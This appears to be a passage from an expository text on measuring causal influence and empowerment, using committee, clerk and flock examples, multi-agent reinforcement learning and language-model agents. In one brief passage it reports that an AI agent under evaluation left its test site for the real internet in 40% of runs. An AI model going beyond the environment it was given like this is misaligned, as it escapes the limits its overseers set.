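In a second version, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent could then get upright over a much wider range of torques than when each agent maximised its own empowerment. Its motor was no stronger, so the extra empowerment came from what its partner did.

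The second test was a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards their neighbours' average heading. Each agent could also steer, and its sensor reported its heading. Shah and colleagues measured alignment with a number that is 1 if all the agents head the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out.

| | Alignment | Average empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only follow their neighbours | Rises towards 1 | Falls steadily |
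| Each agent maximises its own empowerment | Stays near 0 | Stays substantially higher |

The selfish agents formed a single band across the space, with two streams moving in opposite directions. This result depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast it with a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents that tried to keep as many different future views open as possible formed a cohesive, aligned flock.

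Shah and colleagues chose one agent in a flock of 100 as a "leader" and had all the others maximise its empowerment. The others aligned with one another, the leader moved against them, and its empowerment rose. It was not a leader in the ordinary sense, because the others acted to increase its freedom of movement but did not follow it.

These figures measure how well each agent can control its own heading, not the empowerment of the flock. A high average doesn't mean that the agents could turn the whole flock in a chosen direction. Shah and colleagues suggest that groups whose members have high empowerment may be especially easy to steer towards an outside goal, but leave testing this to future work.

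### When "the committee approves" has several meanings

So far, every intervention on a group has set each member's action separately. But people usually summarize what a group does, as in "the committee approved the claim". Suppose a committee has a chair and two ordinary members and decides by majority. It can approve a claim in four ways: unanimously, or with any one of the three voting against.

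If the payments office looks only at the majority, these differences don't matter. But suppose it pays only when the chair is one of those who approved. If someone makes the committee approve by setting the chair's vote and one other to "approve", the office pays. If they set the two ordinary members' votes to "approve" and the chair's to "refuse", it doesn't pay. So do(committee approves) has no definite effect on the payment.

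Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called such interventions ambiguous in 2004. Their example was total cholesterol, as Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Researchers once changed patients' total cholesterol through diet. Some studies found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets could raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart.

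The ambiguity affects the committee's capacity. A refusal always stops the payment, while an approval leads to payment with probability q. If the chair backs every approval, q is 1 and the capacity is 1 bit. If the chair opposes every approval, q and the capacity are both 0. An investigator might instead use the proportions in which the four kinds of approval normally occur. If the members vote by tossing separate coins, q is 3/4 and the capacity is 0.558 bits. If they all copy the manager, every approval is unanimous and the capacity is 1 bit. Using these proportions makes the interventional table depend on the members' habits, a dependence that intervention was supposed to remove.

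*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out another ambiguity. An intervention on a summary could cut every component off from its usual causes, or only force the components to produce the required total. Someone who wanted the committee to approve could replace all three votes, or change one vote only when a claim was about to fail. In the second case, most of the votes still reflect the merits of the claim. If those merits also affect the outcome by another route, they remain a common cause of the votes and the outcome, and the false credit returns.

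Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that comparing two values of a summary can mix unlike cases even without a common cause. For example, claims with one approval might have been approved by the chair alone, and claims with two by the two ordinary members. The claims would then differ in who approved them as well as in how many people did.

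### A condition that removes the ambiguity

The remedy is to use only summaries whose details make no difference. Let a be the full list of members' actions and τ(a) its summary. For a single outcome, the condition is that

$$p(o \mid do(a)) = p(o \mid do(a')) \quad \text{whenever } \tau(a)=\tau(a')$$

In words, any two ways of producing the same summary must have the same effect. The committee's eight possible votes show how this works:

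| Votes to approve | Majority | Majority that includes the chair | Payment if the office follows the majority | Payment if the office requires the chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chair and one other (two ways) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both ordinary members, without the chair | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One or none (four ways) | No | No | No | No |

The majority is a valid summary in the first office because it always matches the payment. It fails in the second office because approvals without the chair's support have the same summary as other approvals but a different effect. Replacing "the committee approved" with "the committee approved with the chair's support" fixes this. Each value of the new summary has one definite effect, and the committee's capacity is 1 bit.

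Ay likewise grouped actions by their effects to remove ghost channels. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) also builds group-level variables from classes of detailed states that have the same effects, and reserves do() for interventions on those variables. A summary that is valid for one outcome can still fail for another. In the first office, for example, the majority determines the payment, but it wouldn't determine whether the chair resigns in protest.

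Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for whole causal models. Every allowed intervention on the members must correspond to an intervention on the group, and both must give the same probabilities at the group level. If an investigator can set one member's action and then another's without undoing the first, the corresponding group interventions must also be compatible.

They prove that averages satisfy this condition in a linear system if every member has the same total effect. Suppose three clerks award grants from two bank accounts, and every pound awarded takes one pound out of the accounts in total, although the clerks draw on them in different proportions. If the average award is £10, the clerks have awarded £30, so an average of £15 has left each account, whoever made the awards. If one clerk's awards also incurred a bank fee, the average award would no longer be enough. (The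 formula that Rubenstein and colleagues print leaves out the number of members and would give £5. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate the theorem with the right factor.)

Restricting the interventions can also make a summary valid. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond to two advertisements in the same way. A model that keeps only each group's vote total and the winner correctly predicts the effects of running the advertisements. The model works because the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. If someone could also set the third voter's vote, it would be unclear which intervention on the group totals matched that change.

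Beckers and Halpern think the condition set by Rubenstein and colleagues is too weak, and the staircase light shows why. Suppose a model leaves Ben out and treats Ann's switch as disconnected, with the light coming on at random half the time. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin, this model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on Ann's switch, so it passes the test even though her switch is connected. If Ben left his switch down, the light would follow Ann's, and no choice of probabilities in the simpler model could reproduce that. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to match for all background probabilities. In stricter versions, the summary determines which interventions correspond, so a modeller can't pair them up in whatever way makes the models agree.

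Some summaries fit no causal graph. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that this is true of total cholesterol and heart disease under the interventions it considers. The two are correlated, so a graph containing only them must have an arrow between them, but neither direction correctly predicts both the effect of changing total cholesterol and the effect of changing heart disease.

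*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) expresses doubt that everyday claims about groups satisfy any consistency condition, however weak. Its example has two groups of two variables, which could be the paces of two clerks in department X and two in department Y. Suppose the first clerk in X sets the pace for the first clerk in Y, and the second clerk in Y sets the pace for the second clerk in X. A manager who wants to raise the average pace in X could speed up its first clerk, which would also speed up Y. He could instead speed up its second clerk, which would not affect Y. Or he could slow down the first clerk and speed up the second by more, which would slow down Y. The influence of X on Y is therefore undefined until someone specifies which clerks in X will change their pace, and by how much.

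## Estimating causal influence from behaviour and experiment

An auditor can estimate the clerk's interventional channel in three ways. She can set some stamps by tossing a coin and see which claims the payments office pays. She can use a model of the office, such as its written procedures, to work out what a different stamp would do. Or she can leave everyone alone and correct the records for the manager's influence, provided she has his commands on file.

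### Randomising, simulating and adjusting

Randomising requires the least knowledge, because a coin toss shares no cause with the payments, not even one nobody has thought of. However, some applicants will get the wrong stamp, and the results are subject to chance. Even if nobody reads the stamps, the share of files paid will rarely be exactly the same for both stamps, and any difference makes the estimated mutual information positive, which looks like influence. With two stamps and two outcomes, the estimate will average about 0.72/N bits over N files when the true value is zero. For 100 files that is 0.007 bits, as much as the true capacity of the clerk whose stamp decided one payment in ten.

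Simulated interventions avoid real experiments, but their results depend on the model. Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, notes that interventional measures need either an experiment or a mathematical model for "virtual interventions". In Runge's example, the climate, experiments are hard to do, and a model may misrepresent important interactions, such as those between El Niño and the Indian monsoon. Runge therefore measures how information passes through a network reconstructed from observations, and calls the result causal only relative to the observed processes.

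Statisticians call the remaining method adjustment. It uses the earlier formula for the interventional channel when the manager's command Z is the only common cause:

$$p(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(o \mid a,z)\,p(z)$$

No term on the right-hand side requires an intervention. The auditor sorts the files by command, finds the share of claims paid for each stamp within each group, and averages each stamp's shares across the groups, weighting each group by how common its command is overall.

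Suppose the clerk miscopies one command in ten, and the payments office follows his stamp half the time and the manager's direct command otherwise. A thousand files would typically look like this:

| Manager's command | Clerk's stamp | Files | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approved | 450 | 450 |
| Approve | Refused | 50 | 25 |
| Refuse | Approved | 50 | 25 |
| Refuse | Refused | 450 | 0 |

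Without the commands, the auditor would see that the office paid 95% of the claims stamped "approved" and 5% of the rest, which gives 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits. Adjustment gives

$$p(O{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1)) = \left(\tfrac{25}{50}\times 0.5\right) + \left(\tfrac{450}{450}\times 0.5\right) = 0.75$$

$$p(O{=}1 \mid do(A{=}0)) = \left(\tfrac{0}{450}\times 0.5\right) + \left(\tfrac{25}{50}\times 0.5\right) = 0.25$$

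The capacity of this channel is 0.189 bits, which is what a randomised experiment would find.

The correction depends entirely on the 100 files where stamp and command disagree. If the clerk slipped on only one file in a hundred, there would be ten such files. The payment might by chance follow the stamp on three of them or on seven, and the estimate would be 0.07 or 0.39 bits (assuming the office treats both kinds of disagreement alike).

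The clerk's departures from the command also have to be accidental. If he departs from it when he spots a forged document, and the payments office also checks for forgeries, then forgery is a second common cause and the auditor has to adjust for it.

### When the clerk always obeys

If the clerk never slips, the two middle rows of the table are empty, and the adjustment formula asks the auditor to divide zero by zero. Let q be the probability of payment when the stamp says "approved" against a refusal, and r the probability when it says "refused" against an approval. If the payment always matches the command in the records, the formula becomes

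$$p(O{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1)) = 0.5 + 0.5q \qquad p(O{=}1 \mid do(A{=}0)) = 0.5r$$

The records contain no information about q or r. If q = 0 and r = 1, nobody follows the stamp and the capacity is zero. If q = 1 and r = 0, the stamp alone determines whether a claim is paid and the capacity is 1 bit. The records do show the direction of any effect. An "approved" stamp gives a payment probability of at least 0.5 and a "refused" stamp at most 0.5, so approving a claim can't make payment less likely than refusing it.

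Adjustment therefore works only if every action has some chance of occurring under every value of the common cause, a condition that statisticians call positivity. The auditor can create the missing cases by choosing one stamp in twenty by coin toss, so that about 25 stamps in a thousand contradict the manager. Or she can assume that the office would treat this clerk's stamps as it treats those of a less reliable colleague, but then the answer depends on that assumption.

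### Rewarding agents for influence

Researchers who train artificial agents can often find q and r directly, because they own the equivalent of the payments office. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents to play two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast.

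Some agents earned an extra reward for influencing others. In the basic version, agent k acts first. Agent j's neural network then turns k's action, together with everything j sees and remembers (z), into probabilities for j's own action. The program also feeds j's network the actions that k could have taken instead, and averages the results in proportion to how likely k was to take each one. The reward is the relative entropy between j's actual probabilities and this average:

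$$c = \sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid a_k,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a_j \mid a_k,z)}{\sum_{a'_k} p(a'_k \mid z)\,p(a_j \mid a'_k,z)}$$

Only the network's inputs affect j's probabilities, so changing k's action while holding z fixed is a true intervention, and no common cause can distort the result.

Mutual information is the average of the rewards k receives for its individual actions. Suppose k gives one signal 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and j copies it. k receives log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for the common signal and log2(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for the rare one. The average over k's own behaviour is 0.469 bits, which is the conditional mutual information I(A_k;A_j|z). Jaques and colleagues prove that the average reward and the mutual information are equal in general, provided k's actions come from its own policy. They also tried other ways of comparing probabilities, and the best-scoring agents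 in the basic version of Cleanup used one for which the equality doesn't hold. When it does hold, an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation receives no reward, even if j would have responded to a different action.

The groups' final total rewards were:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for influence | 89 | 485 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
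| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward based on the agent's own predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

An earlier method, which let agents see one another's rewards, had scored 275 and 750. These results show that the influence reward helps with training, but not how well it measures influence. A smaller test, in which one agent could either eat apples or first release another agent from a box, is more relevant to measurement. The agent never opened the box without the influence reward, but opened it in 88% of runs with the reward. The reward rose sharply when it released the other agent.

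In one run of Cleanup, an influencer moved only when there were apples to fetch, and an agent that couldn't see the apples treated its movement as a sign of them. The movement causally influenced the other agent, because it would have had the same effect even if there had been no apples. But the information the influencer passed on came from the apples.

In the last row of the table, the agents no longer had access to one another's networks. Each learned to predict the others by watching them, using its own view and memory as inputs. Its choices depend only on those inputs, so common causes are still not a problem, but untried actions are a problem because the agent has never seen how anyone responds to them.

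The same limit applies to the test that Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius used to detect when a robot arm could affect an object. The test conditions on the state and weights all actions equally, but it still can't determine the outcome of a movement the arm has never made.

### Learning the causal graph from experience

More recent work also tries to learn which arrows exist. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a simulated robot's recorded movements to infer which features of the state and which components of the action affect its reward. They swap the irrelevant features between recordings to make extra training data. They also give the robot a bonus for empowerment, computed as the mutual information between action and next state given the current state, with more weight on the action components that affect reward.

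Across eight walking, running and reaching tasks, removing the empowerment bonus lowered the average score every time. The score fell by 13% for a simulated cheetah (from 12,594 to 10,986) and by under 2% for a four-legged "ant". Each figure comes from only four training runs, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. As with the apple games, better scores are only indirect evidence that the inferred arrows are right.

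The actions came from the robot's own policy and were not separately randomised. Cao and colleagues assume that the state is fully observed, which rules out hidden common causes. This assumption matters less for estimating the effects of actions, because the policy chooses them using only the recorded state. But a hidden variable could still influence both a feature of the state and the reward, making the feature look like a cause of the reward.

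They also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the structure of the graph requires it. A perfectly obedient clerk violates this assumption. Once the command is known, his stamp gives no further information about the payment, even if the stamp causes it, so the method would miss the arrow from stamp to payment. The robot avoids this problem because its training encourages it to vary its actions.

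### Language-model agents

AI agents built on language models produce long logs of actions and results, which researchers can use to try to estimate the agents' empowerment. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) do this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* for agents that play text games, browse websites and use customer-service tools. They estimate I(A;S′|S), where A is the action, S is the current state and S′ is the state a random number of steps later. A neural network learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys, once given only the current observation and once given the action too. The estimate is based on how much the action improves the network's predictions.

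In two games small enough for direct counting, the network's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the values from counting. This agreement shows that the network estimates the mutual information well. But the counts also came from logged behaviour, so they don't show how much of that information is causal.

The agent chose the actions in these logs, and the goal in its prompt may be a common cause of its current and later actions. Suppose a shopping agent's goal is to find either a printer or a camera, with equal probability. On the home page, it clicks on a picture of the product, which does nothing, and then searches for the product by name. The click shares 1 bit of mutual information with the page where the agent ends up. If someone switched the click to the other product's picture, the agent would still search for the right product, so the click's causal influence is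 zero. The goal is a common cause, like the manager, and conditioning on the current page doesn't remove its effect because every run starts on the same page.

The goal is on record, so an investigator could adjust for it. But if an agent always searches for what its prompt names, the goal fully determines its action, as with the perfect copyist. Given the goal, the search would then have zero mutual information with the outcome, just like the useless click. To distinguish the search from the click, the investigator would have to replace the agent's action at randomly chosen steps and let the agent continue from there.

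Song and colleagues want a measure that predicts general ability, so the common cause may matter little for their purpose. An agent that pursues its goals consistently will reveal them in its early actions, and it will probably also succeed more often. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all since superseded, on four groups of web tasks. Estimated empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of the groups (0.83 to 0.94) and not at all in the fourth. Across all sixteen combinations of model and task group, the correlation was 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few points.

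Some of the failures did not involve common causes. In 40% of its runs, Qwen left the test site for the real internet, where it reached many different pages and completed no tasks. On a set of retail tasks that every model mostly failed, smaller models made various invalid requests and got various error messages back. Those pages and messages were real effects of the agents' actions, so randomising wouldn't remove them from the measure.

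The most convincing result concerns logging in to a modified shopping site, where a GPT-4o agent had to find an administrator's password on a hidden page and did so in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative on average, so the second value reflects approximation error. Because the site is built so that a valid login opens the administrator's pages, the causal interpretation here doesn't depend on the log.

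### Children, adults and the star machines

People face the same estimation problem from infancy, and they seem to treat actions as a special kind of evidence. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. The children then pushed the car themselves to get the light. When the car had moved on its own, they looked towards the light but didn't try to produce it. Children start to infer what to do from correlations alone at about the age of four.

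In their first study, published in December 2025, Yiu and colleagues showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. A narrator dropped stars into slots of different sizes, three times per slot, and a new star came out each time. The narrator chose the slots by a fixed plan, so nothing else could have influenced both slot and star.

| Machine | What comes out | Empowerment over the star's size |
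|---|---|---|
| "Purely controllable" | The same size from every slot | 0 bits |
| "Purely variable" | A random size | 0 bits |
| "Controllable and variable" | A size that matches the slot | log2 3 = 1.585 bits |

The values in bits follow from the definition. They show that "controllable" here means predictable, because a machine that always gives the same star offers no control over the star's size.

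The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. Nobody had seen this slot in use, so the participants had to predict the effect of an untried action. On the third machine they could do so by assuming that its pattern continued, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the right slot, compared with 33% expected by chance. Asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the third. Only 20% of children and about 7% of adults chose the random one. (The paper prints 66.7% for the adults, which can't be right given the 75%.)

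A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. One controlled size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Participants picked the slots themselves. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size.

Most of these questions gave people a goal they could reliably reach with only one machine, so the answers are good evidence of causal understanding but weaker evidence that people value empowerment for its own sake. The closest test of whether they do was asking which machine they would keep to play with. 59% of adults still chose the third machine, but the children's choices were spread about evenly.

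Yiu and colleagues argue that seeking empowerment and learning causes support each other. To raise the mutual information between actions and outcomes, a learner has to vary what it does and look for outcomes that change with its actions, as an experimenter does. Random noise can captivate a learner that seeks only novelty, but it has no value for one that seeks empowerment. Learning which action has which effect also lets the learner bring about more outcomes on purpose. Three-month-olds with one foot tied to a mobile by a ribbon kicked to make it move. A 2023 study found that infants alternated between kicking and keeping still, which reveals more about their influence than constant kicking would.

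The claim that an accurate causal model will "necessarily" increase empowerment is too strong. A clerk who discovers that nobody reads his stamps has a better model of the office, but his real influence is still zero and his estimate of it has fallen from 1 bit to zero. A learner motivated only by empowerment would also have little reason to study causes it cannot influence, such as the moon's effect on the tides.

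### Actions the system never meets

An imposed action may put a system in a situation it has never been in. Suppose the obedient clerk's stamps have matched the manager's commands for twenty years, and the auditor reverses one stamp. The payments office might follow the stamp, or someone might ring the manager because the mismatch looks like fraud. A critic could say that the phone call is a reaction to the auditor's experiment and isn't evidence of how the office normally works.

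But if the question is what the clerk could bring about by disobeying, the phone call is part of the answer. A causal claim can also make sense when the intervention isn't feasible. As Yiu and colleagues put it, saying that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if we could move the moon.

This reply explains what the claim means, but the auditor still has to measure the effect, and her interventions can change the mechanism. If she reverses half the stamps for a month, the payments office may learn to ignore them all, but if she reverses only one, she learns how the office responds to a first surprise. The capacity calculation assumes that the table stays the same however the clerk uses his stamps. With fair commands, a clerk who chose his stamps by coin toss would contradict the manager on half the files, and the office might stop tolerating contradictions after hundreds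 of them.

A more cautious investigator could consider only the situations that the system actually encounters. Runge notes that a series of observations covering all of a system's possible states can partly replace an experiment, because virtual interventions can then use values that actually occur. Jaques and colleagues take a similar approach with their reward, which weights each alternative action by how likely the agent was to take it. For the obedient clerk, this approach leaves no alternatives to compare, because he was never likely to use a different stamp.
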